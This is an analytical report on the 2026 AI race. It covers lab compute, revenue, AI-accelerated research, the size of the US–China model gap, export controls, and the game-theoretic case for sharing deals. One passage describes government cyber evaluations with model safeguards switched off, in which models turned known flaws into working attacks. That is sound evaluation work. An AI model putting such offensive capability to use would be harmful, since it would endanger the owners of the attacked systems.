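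Companies that own AI chips don't necessarily use them to build frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs other services or belongs to smaller firms. OpenAI's share of the world total was about 11% (this report's calculation). In early 2025, the *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI, predicted that the two or three largest developers would each reach 15–20% by the end of 2027. They may still do so, but a challenger with enough money could find chips to rent today.

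### Revenue, valuations and staff

Anthropic's revenue was over $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $4.73 billion in the first quarter and $787 million a year earlier, according to newmoney's *Anthropic* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two companies started with equal revenue and grew at those rates, the faster-growing one would have about three times the other's revenue after a year.

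Todd also describes how this could reinforce itself, since more revenue pays for more compute, which produces better models and more revenue. This loop is the best reason to think a commercial lead might last. But OpenAI was the larger company for years, and Anthropic still caught up. In August 2026 private markets valued Anthropic at about $1 trillion and OpenAI at about $894 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO could beat SpaceX for biggest IPO of 2026* (2026). The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026) reports that when Anthropic published its filing to go public in October, its expected valuation was $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

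The valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI mostly reflect expectations of ordinary commercial success, the outcome in which rivals need insurance least. Most investors probably expect both companies to sell a great deal of software in a world where neither wins outright. They would pay little for the chance that one company takes control of everything, because they could not be sure that it would still honour their shares. The August valuations would translate into odds of about 53 to 47 on winning the race (own arithmetic) only if shares paid out solely when their company won and the prize was the same for both.

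Restrictions on hiring have affected the whole industry, and would matter more for the size of the field than for the ranking of companies. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* describes two changes that make it harder to recruit from abroad. A White House proclamation, issued in September 2025 or later, put a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which American firms use to hire skilled foreigners, and green-card filings by Microsoft and others were suspended in October 2026. A company that already has a strong team may suffer less than one still building its team, but that is not evidence of which leading company has the best people.

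### Whether AI research makes a lead grow

A lead could last much longer if each company's best model helped build the next one. Anthropic divides the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task. Each month it rates how much of that work its own model, Claude, does. Globaia reports that the share Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task and a person approves the result, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Claude fully automated none of the tasks. Claude also produced the ratings, which exactly matched those of Anthropic's staff 59% of the time.

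Between August and October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain, and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause.

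Anthropic's speed-up affects the odds only if Anthropic is speeding up relative to its rivals, and METR studied only Anthropic's speed-up. When METR included other companies' models in the trend, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Globaia reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic may have been behind in 2025, in which case some of its apparent acceleration was catching up. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests, in which case 1.4 is too low.

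The evidence from inside companies is also hard to check. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in an Anthropic risk report for its sample size, question framing and other faults. Even a large gain in coding speed may do little for research as a whole. In a discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa, one reader considered a case where coding takes half of a researcher's time and every project needs a fixed mix of coding and other work. Instantaneous coding would then at most double the researcher's output.

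Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reasons are understandable, but without that evidence OpenAI and Google are less able to judge their own chances. The models behind the speed-up were also unreleased when METR studied them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. A ranking of public models in September would have missed them, along with any unreleased models at OpenAI and Google.

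OpenAI aims to have an AI system that can carry out research by March 2028 and says it is making strong progress, but it has no comparable measurement. There is not yet a common measure of how far each company has automated its research.

A shared speed-up would also widen the gap in progress between companies, even if the follower never fell further behind in time. Suppose a rival reaches every milestone three months after the leader. If both companies start moving twice as fast, that three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old pace, and if they move four times as fast, it equals a year (own arithmetic). In the contest formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, doubling a gap that gave the leader a 77% chance of winning raises that chance to 92%.

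METR's data are not yet enough to distinguish a one-time jump in the pace of AI progress from a process in which each gain speeds up the next. Globaia summarises a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which 2027 would see about two years' worth of progress at the old pace after a one-time jump, or four to five years' worth if the gains compound. If they compound, a company that was three months ahead when the process began might be very hard to catch, though rivals might still do so if they learned the same methods from former employees or published work.

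The size of Anthropic's lead also affects its obligations. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the company has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. But its promise to delay a model past that threshold depends on clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and public rankings can hardly provide that evidence.

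### What bettors expect

On 14 August 2026, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave Anthropic a 66.2% chance of having the best AI at the end of the year, OpenAI 14.5% and xAI 9.4%, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). They had traded more than $8.7 million on the question.

Kalshi settles the bet using LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A company could win by being slightly more popular on 31 December and lose the lead in January. The International Business Times points out that none of the leading companies has defined what winning the race would mean, and that a lead in a public test, higher revenue and wider use are different. A decisive strategic advantage is different from all three.

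The bet does help show how much a strong favourite would matter. If the four prices are the odds of winning the whole prize, and everyone else together has a 9.9% chance, the surplus from a sharing deal in the 10,000-unit example would be about 95% of the prize with logarithmic utility and 51% with square-root utility (own arithmetic). A deal would therefore still offer large gains even if bettors were right about who would lead and the leader won everything.

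### A deal among five companies

Forethought applies Moorhouse's model to two great powers but says the argument could also cover companies. Suppose five companies compete for the 10,000 units, and each loser ends up with 1. The leader has a 60% chance of winning and the other four have 10% each.

With logarithmic utility, the leader would accept 10^(4 × 0.6), or about 251 units, and each rival would accept 10^(4 × 0.1), or about 2.5. The surplus is about 97% of the prize. With square-root utility, the leader would accept (1 + 99 × 0.6)², or about 3,648 units, and each rival would accept (1 + 99 × 0.1)², or about 119. The surplus is about 59% of the prize.

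| Leader's chance | Each rival's chance | Surplus, logarithmic utility | Surplus, square-root utility | Least the leader would accept, square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 99.7% | 78% | 4% |
| 0.40 | 0.15 | 99% | 73% | 16% |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 97% | 59% | 36% |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 84% | 34% | 64% |
| 0.90 | 0.025 | 60% | 18% | 81% |

If a leader with a 60% chance of winning and square-root utility faced a single rival, a deal would create a surplus of only 47%. The surplus is larger with four rivals because each of them faces a much worse gamble alone and will settle for less. (All figures are original calculations.)

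As the leader's chance of winning rises, the terms of a deal become unequal long before the gain from making one disappears. With square-root utility, the leader would turn down an equal fifth of the prize once its chance passed about 44%. At 60%, it would want at least 36% of the prize, leaving at most 16% for each of the other four companies. With logarithmic utility, it would accept an equal fifth until its chance reached about 83%.

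If the leader refuses to join, the other four can still insure one another by agreeing to split the prize equally if any of them wins. Each would then have a 40% chance of 2,500 units instead of a 10% chance of 10,000. Each company's certainty equivalent would rise from 119 units to about 424 with square-root utility, and from 2.5 to about 23 with logarithmic utility (own arithmetic). The four still have a reason to make this smaller deal when there is a visible leader, because they are equally uncertain about which of them might overtake it.

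More parties also make a deal harder to negotiate. Forethought notes that any participant can hold out for better terms, and that coordination takes more effort as the number of participants grows. Even if four companies agreed on terms, they would still have to decide whether to admit a fifth with slightly worse odds.

The lead changes often enough that the top companies still have reason to insure against falling behind, unless Anthropic's private advantage is far larger than its public one. OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level in June, and Google and Meta were close enough that a good new model could have put either in front. The concentration of resources leaves outsiders in a different position. A company with no serious chance of building the strongest AI has nothing to offer the leaders in return for a share, and neither do most countries. An early deal may never have been possible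 for these outsiders. Their best hope is a promise to the public, such as the Windfall Clause, which does not require them to offer anything in return.

### Who in a company wants insurance

The example treats each company as one cautious person, but a company's owners, managers and employees bear very different risks.

An investor who owns equal stakes in all five companies needs no insurance against any one of them losing. If a fund owned 5% of each, it would receive about 500 units whoever won, and a deal among the companies would only move money between its own holdings. Such a fund might support a deal that made the race less wasteful or less dangerous, but not to spread its risk.

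Some of the largest companies have already spread their risk across AI developers. Astral Codex Ten estimated in March 2026 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft each owned about 10% of Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft also back OpenAI, while Google develops competing models itself. Suppose Google has a 10% chance of winning the race and Anthropic has 60%, and Google would receive a tenth of Anthropic's prize, or 1,000 units, if Anthropic won. Under square-root utility, that stake would raise Google's certainty equivalent from 119 units to about 857 (own arithmetic). Google therefore already has some of the protection a sharing deal would provide, and would ask for more before giving up its chance of winning.

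Ordinary investors can now do something similar, since SpaceX went public in June 2026 and Anthropic in November. That removes part of the obstacle to hedging that Bostrom and colleagues described. But share prices change with a company's odds of winning. Ignoring any premium for risk, a claim to 1,000 units if Anthropic wins should cost about 200 units when Anthropic has a one-in-five chance and 600 when it has three in five (own arithmetic). Someone who waits for a clear leader can still buy protection, but the price will take up most of the payout. Shares protect people against losing money but not power, and only while the winner respects property rights.

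Employees and founders have more reason to want insurance, since many have most of their wealth in a single company. But a stock market listing reduces their need for a deal between rivals. Once the usual temporary restrictions on insider sales after a listing expire, an engineer at Anthropic can sell some shares and buy Google's. A founder can sell too, but may not want to, because selling could mean giving up control. Keeping the shares can be very risky. Hindustan Times reports that SpaceX's shares rose to around $225 within weeks of its listing and then fell to about $104.

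A founder who is already a billionaire might care much less about another billion than about being the person who builds superintelligence. Employees with all their savings in one company have the strongest financial reason to want a deal, but they usually have no power to sign one. Diversified investors may have the votes but little need for the insurance a deal provides.

One proposal would turn the Windfall Clause into insurance for shareholders. Each company would sign only if its rivals did, and the winner would pay part of its windfall to the shareholders of the losing companies. Any one company is more likely to lose to a rival than to win, so its shareholders might gladly accept a smaller windfall in exchange for a payment if it loses. Founders and early employees could benefit a lot because their wealth is often concentrated in one company, while an index fund that holds shares in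 all of the companies would gain nothing.

Competition law is an obstacle to such a deal. Suppose one of the five companies could spend 50 units on improving its models and raise its chance of winning by one percentage point. Without a deal, that extra chance is worth about 100 units on average, so the company spends the money. If all five had agreed to split the prize equally, its share would be the same whoever won, so it would keep the 50 units (own arithmetic). Someone worried about a reckless race would see this as one of the deal's main benefits, but to a competition authority it looks like rivals agreeing not to compete, which would leave customers with worse products or higher prices.

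The companies have already faced this reaction. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly endorsed a call to slow AI development, and critics called their informal agreement a cartel, according to the International Business Times. They had not proposed to share profits. A contract that paid the losers would be much easier to attack, and under present law its signatories would probably need a government's permission first. Banks have a comparable arrangement in deposit insurance, through which they jointly cover some of the losses when one of them fails, but it exists because legislators created it.

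## How clear the American lead over China is

The company with the leading AI model changes every few months, but so far it has always been American. Epoch AI found that American developers had made every model to lead its index since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025. Estimates published since then run from a few weeks to nine months, though one of the most quoted is a percentage rather than a length of time.

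### Why the estimates disagree

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests models for the American government as part of the standards agency NIST, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, measured how well GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could carry out hacking tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* did the same for its successor, GLM-5.3, using an Epoch AI index. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger Zvi, gives a personal estimate of the gap for a very large model from Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up. The smallest estimate comes from a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst and is reported in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

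Most of these Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run or adapt them. Epoch AI also tracks how far open-weight models in general trail closed ones.

| Model (all 2026) | What the test covered | Gap behind the best American or closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | Hacking, software, science, reasoning, mathematics | 8 months | CAISI |
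| GLM-5.2, June | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| Kimi K3, July | Overall judgement | At least 4 months, probably 6 | Zvi |
| GLM-5.3, August | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Best open-weight models since January | General index | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September | LiveBench, a general test | 3% of the score | The Business Times |

The 3% figure compares DeepSeek's score of 81.1 with Anthropic's best of 83.4. The gap was about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. But a percentage gap depends heavily on how hard the questions are. If nearly every good model can answer them, the scores bunch together near the top even when the models differ in other abilities. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 3% lower than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one set of competition mathematics problems (97% against 100%) and 55% lower on difficult hacking challenges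 (32% against 71%) (relative differences, own arithmetic).

CAISI tries to avoid this problem by estimating one ability level for each model and one difficulty level for each task. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a high score on easy tasks and a lower score on hard ones can reflect the same ability. The lag is the number of months since the best American model first reached the Chinese model's current ability. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

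In its own technical report, DeepSeek rated V4 Pro roughly level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's results, so the company had not simply made up its scores. CAISI and DeepSeek reached different conclusions mainly because they used different tests. CAISI fixed its list in advance and included two tests that developers could not have practised on, and V4 Pro did much worse than GPT-5.5 on both. DeepSeek picked its own tests and had a reason to show the ones on which V4 Pro did well.

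CAISI is part of the US government, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that it probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart showed the gap widening, while the independent index from Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady.

The American lead also looks smaller just after a Chinese release and larger just after an American one. When Kimi K3 came out in July, Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, with the top three models within three points of each other. By mid-September it was ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released newer models in the meantime.

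The late-November estimate of nine months is weaker than the others. Tom's Hardware presents it as what could happen if new American restrictions are effective, and does not say who calculated it. The same article describes Barry's result as a gap in intelligence, although the result covers only hacking. The article has better evidence in its report that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. But part of the change in that gap since July comes from new tests that Artificial Analysis added, on which Chinese models do worse.

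A gap of four to eight months fits most of this evidence. The claim that China has caught up relies mainly on public tests and on evidence from the weeks after a strong release. The claim of a nine-month gap is based on a guess about restrictions that have only just begun. All the estimates, like the company rankings, leave out unreleased models.

### What a month is worth

A lead of a given length means more when models are improving quickly, for countries as well as companies. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, based on the length of the tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4.4 months, and the task length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, so the leader could do tasks 1.7 times as long. If the doubling time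 halved, the same lead would mean tasks three times as long (own arithmetic). Zvi makes this point about Kimi K3, which he says is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but "the months are denser now".

Mozilla also calculated that open-weight models were doubling faster than closed ones, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months (own arithmetic). It would be unwise to rely on this projection. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy. Most people who can download the largest open models lack the hardware to run them, and the best model that fits on a single server was ten points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index.

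A lab can also catch up on one kind of task while falling behind on another. The research firm SemiAnalysis says DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on the measure the firm uses for that period. But in September OpenAI had already released o1-preview, the first of a new kind of model that works through a problem at length before answering. Anyone who used the older tests that December would have concluded that the two sides were level.

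CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800, on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 would therefore be expected to solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving (own arithmetic). That is a big advantage to a customer choosing a model, but not necessarily to a country.

### Chips, and who may rent them

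The American lead is wider and steadier in computing power than in models. As noted in the previous section, Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. That leaves less than 30% for everyone else, including China, Europe, the Gulf states and smaller American firms.

China is trying to make its own chips, mainly through Huawei. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each had equalled an Nvidia H100, they would have added only about 1% to the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025 (own arithmetic). Huawei has presumably increased its output since then, but its chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. By Tom's Hardware's figures, one Nvidia Rubin has about the same raw speed on dense workloads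 as 18 of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chips. Each Ascend has half the Rubin's memory and moves data in and out of it about a fifth as fast.

Chinese developers have adapted well to these limits. In August Z.ai anonymously tested a model on OpenRouter, a marketplace of models for programmers, and it processed about 23 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in six days. News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026) repeats the company's claim that all of this processing ran on Chinese chips. DeepSeek says that V4.1 Flash needs a quarter as much fast memory as its predecessor to keep track of a conversation, and in late September it announced that it was building software with Huawei for the Ascend chips, according to Inc. Russia. But these examples mostly concern running finished models, and training a new frontier model is harder on weak chips.

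Chinese companies often trained their models on American chips in other countries. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and a year later it barred sales in third countries to companies with headquarters in China. It did not clearly bar those companies from renting chips there. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for chips then fell in China and rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where new data centres sold computing time to Chinese customers.

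The rule that the Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026 is meant to end this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre anywhere that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five big American developers, was using over 800 times as much at the end of 2025 (own arithmetic). A foreign data centre that already has the chips also needs permission if it later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule exempts recommender systems like those that shops and social networks use, but it covers anyone who trains a model abroad and supplies it to a Chinese firm, according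 to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

It is too early to see the effect in Chinese models. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Still, Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity.

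The rule could also fail or be withdrawn. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to tell companies its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and that it supported a bill that would have given it the power to regulate such services. Both facts would help anyone challenging the rule in court. The announcement also said the rule was written at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

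The United States loosened its export controls as recently as January, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. In May the bureau reminded sellers that Chinese-owned firms abroad still needed licences (Tolomia, 2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the November rule (Global Times, 2026), and the two presidents met three days after its release. The American lead in compute therefore depends partly on policy, and the US government could give up some of it in exchange for something it wanted from Beijing.

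### Learning from the leader's answers

A company that is behind can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. This is much cheaper than discovering the same methods independently. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of using hundreds of fraudulent accounts to hold 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, according to PJ Media's *Chinese Company Releases AI Model That Is Fueling Awe* (2026). The American government has accused Chinese developers more generally of industrial-scale distillation. Several of China's leading laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

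Zvi thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, but that this is nowhere near the whole explanation for Kimi K3. The model is also very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with about 1.6 trillion for the biggest Chinese models before it. Its preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the earlier Chinese trend.

A joint British and American test may show a limit of distillation. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how far models could get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2% and took full control in 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and never took full control, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on in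 the public versions. A rival learning from those versions would see few examples of the most dangerous work, so distillation would help it less there. This explanation is a guess, but it fits a model that is close to the frontier in ordinary coding and far behind in building attacks.

American companies are making distillation harder. Anthropic described new defences in October, and developers increasingly hide the reasoning their models produce before an answer, because that reasoning is especially useful to a rival. Anthropic's pause in releasing new frontier models, announced for safety reasons, has the side effect of preventing outsiders from using those models' outputs to copy them.

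Distillation matters for a deal because, as long as it works, it keeps China close behind the United States, with a gap of several months. If it stops working, the gap may widen, or Chinese companies may put more effort into their own methods, one of which could be better than any American method. The odds would then be harder to estimate in both directions.

### People, money, power and factories

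The flow of researchers has helped the United States for decades, but it now helps less than it did. MacroPolo, then the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, tracked where researchers with papers at a leading AI conference had studied and worked. In 2022, 47% of the top fifth had taken their first degree in China, compared with 18% in the United States. America still employed the largest share of that group, but its share had fallen from 59% to 42% in three years, while China's had risen from 11% to 28%. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field. The visa fee and the suspended green-card filings described in the previous section probably push the American share down further, since Chinese graduates are the largest group of researchers that American companies could lose.

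American companies have far more money to spend. Z.ai spent 3.18 billion yuan (about $450 million) on research and development in 2025, and its revenue was less than a quarter of that. OpenAI's budget for compute alone that year was nearly 40 times Z.ai's research and development spending (own arithmetic). Z.ai is small next to Alibaba or ByteDance, but the whole Chinese AI industry has trouble making money. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the 3% figure, thinks the industry could stay unprofitable until 2030 because of a price war among more than 1,100 language models.

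China has the advantage in energy and manufacturing. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds new capacity much faster, so a Chinese company with enough chips would have less trouble powering them. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories in China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, over half of the world total, while American factories installed about 34,000. These advantages don't make language models better, but they could matter a great deal later if the contest depends on who can turn advanced AI into machines, weapons and more chips.

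### What each side believes

Even in mid-2026, people in Washington were unsure where the United States stood. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) reports that some experts thought the country was at least three years ahead when the first chip controls came in. By July 2026 the lead seemed to have shrunk to weeks, and analysts quoted by Shen (2026) in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* thought Kimi K3 might narrow the gap that far. Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies the competition at the American Enterprise Institute, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." In September, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile".

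Many of the people who comment on the size of the gap have an interest in the answer. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded to Kimi K3 by arguing that the United States must not slow its companies down with regulation, an argument that a small gap supports. Lea concludes that China's gains raise doubts about export controls, while Tom's Hardware treats the same controls as a serious threat to Chinese progress. Zvi complains that a great many people want to announce that China has caught up, for reasons ranging from affection for open models to dislike of OpenAI.

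In China, Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 closes the gap with America, and Alibaba presents its Qwen3.8-Max as a challenger to the best American models. The government is more cautious. China's leaders call for faster development and technological self-reliance, as one would expect if they thought China was behind, though they might also do so if it were level. When Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that AI could help hackers find and exploit flaws, he cited Claude and GPT as examples.

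All these people are talking about existing models, and none of them gives a probability that one country will get to the most advanced AI first. The AI 2027 scenario follows the race to an end, and in it an American company stays a few months ahead even after Chinese spies steal one of its models. But its forecasters offered it as one plausible future, so it doesn't provide a probability either.

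### From months to odds

The probability that the United States is still ahead when the race ends depends on how much the gap could change before then. Suppose, for illustration, that the lead moves up and down at random, with a standard deviation of six months over one year. Over four years the standard deviation would be twelve months rather than twenty-four, because random movements partly cancel out. If the lead today is L months and the race ends in T years, that probability is Φ(L / (6√T)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

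| American lead today | Chance of being ahead if the race ends in 1 year (own arithmetic) | If it ends in 4 years (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 57% | 53% |
| 4 months | 75% | 63% |
| 7 months | 88% | 72% |
| 9 months | 93% | 77% |

Nobody knows the right standard deviation. Six months only roughly fits a gap that moved between four and 14 months in about three years, with America ahead throughout. If something keeps bringing the lead back towards seven months, as distillation might, a longer race would help China much less than the last column suggests. But if China's effort speeds up as it builds its own chips, a longer race would help it more.

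On these odds, both countries could still gain from a sharing deal across the whole range. In the 10,000-unit example, a seven-month lead with four years to go gives a surplus of about 92% of the prize with logarithmic utility and 40% with square-root utility. With one year to go, the surplus falls to 67% and 21% (own arithmetic). An even split is much more doubtful. With square-root utility, the United States would refuse one if its chance of winning were above about 70%, and a seven-month lead puts it above that even with four years to go. With logarithmic utility, it would refuse only above about 92%, which would require a nine-month lead with one year to go.

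Disagreement over the size of the American lead may do more to prevent a deal than the lead itself. Suppose that Beijing believes DeepSeek's figure of two months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Washington believes CAISI's figure of eight, and both expect the race to end in a year. The United States then puts its chance of winning at about 91%, while China puts the American chance at only 63%. With square-root utility, their minimum demands add up to about 97% of the prize, so they have almost nothing to gain from a deal. If both believed the eight-month figure, about 16% of the prize would be left over, and if both believed the two-month figure, 46% would be (own arithmetic).

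### When a lead of months would be decisive

Whoever is ahead in models at the end will not necessarily take everything, though all these calculations are based on that assumption. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. Those four years were far longer than any current estimate of its lead in AI, but they did not give it control of the world's resources. It had few bombs at first, and it chose not to use them to stop the Soviet Union from catching up.

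AI could be different if it speeds up its own development. In the AI Futures Project's model, described in the previous section, compounding gains would fit four to five years of progress at the old pace into 2027. A seven-month lead during such a year would equal 28 to 35 months of ordinary progress (own arithmetic), and the gap might keep growing. China's chip shortage would hurt it most in this scenario, because automated researchers need computing power. The November rule may therefore matter more to who wins than its effect on next year's Chinese models would suggest.

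The leader would still have to turn better AI into power over a large, nuclear-armed country. Hacking is the closest current example. On the hardest part of the joint test, the leading AI took full control in about half the cases, while AI that was months behind did so in none. But the weaker side can also do harm, since Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Most other routes to power require factories, power stations and armies, which take years to build, and China is well placed to build them. If a leading country needs three years to turn its advantage into power, a rival seven months behind has plenty of time to reach the same level of AI. The rival has much less time if AI can also design and run the factories.

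Even if the United States leads, the leader may be an American company rather than the government, because companies own the models.

Doubt about whether a lead will be decisive changes what each side would demand. Suppose again that the United States is seven months ahead with a year to go, but that whoever is ahead at the end has only a one-in-three chance of controlling everything. Otherwise the two countries get half each. With square-root utility, the least the United States would accept is 59% of the total, down from 78% when the winner takes everything, because its lead is worth less. The least China would accept rises from about 2% to 26%, because losing the race would probably not ruin it. The surplus falls from 21% to 15% (own arithmetic), so the two would have somewhat less to gain from a deal, but any deal would leave China with at least a quarter of the total.

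## What leading companies and governments have agreed to so far

On most of the odds estimated above, the leading AI companies could still gain a great deal by agreeing to share advanced AI, and so could the United States and China if they were cautious enough. But their agreements and proposals in 2026 concern safety, speed and the military use of AI. A leader has reason to prefer these deals because it can slow down along with everyone else and still be ahead afterwards, whereas a sharing deal requires it to give up part of the prize.

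### Which deals suit the side that is ahead

A deal on the pace of AI development can preserve the leader's advantage or remove it. Under a speed limit, all developers slow their progress by the same proportion, so the leader stays ahead. Under a ceiling, no developer may go beyond a certain level for a time, so the leader waits while its rivals catch up.

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China with a year to go, which gives it an 88% chance of winning under the previous section's assumptions. Suppose also that an uncontrolled race carries a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves each country with 1 of the 10,000 units, and that any deal would remove this risk. A speed limit would keep the American chance of winning at 88%, while a six-month ceiling would cut the lead to one month and the chance to 57%. The table shows how many guaranteed units each side would value as highly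 as each option, assuming square-root utility.

| Option | Worth to the United States (own arithmetic) | Worth to China (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled race | 5,000 | 110 |
| Speed limit | 7,770 | 170 |
| Six-month ceiling | 3,300 | 1,900 |
| Even split | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Of the deals, the speed limit is the best for the United States and the least helpful to China. Making the race safe is worth a lot to the United States, which will probably win, and little to China, which would probably lose anyway. An even split is worth no more to the United States than racing, even though the race has a one-in-five chance of ending in ruin.

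A very cautious leader would prefer the even split to the speed limit. With logarithmic utility, the United States would still value the even split at 5,000 units but the speed limit at only about 3,300 (own arithmetic). A leader that wants a speed limit but refuses to share is therefore less cautious than that, believes its lead is larger, or doubts that a sharing deal would hold.

A leader also gains nothing from slowing down unless it fears a disaster. Without that danger, the race would already be worth 7,770 units to the United States, and a speed limit would only delay the prize.

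Slowing down has a drawback even for a worried leader, because it gives rivals time to build chips, copy methods or steal models. If a speed limit stretched the race from one year to two, and chance events kept moving the lead at the same yearly rate, the American chance of winning would fall from 88% to about 80% (this report's arithmetic). A leader should therefore want a speed limit together with measures that stop its rivals from using the extra time.

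### How the companies responded to calls for a slowdown

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. Zvi reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stresses that the signatories wanted the option of slowing down later. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and signing did not commit them to any action.

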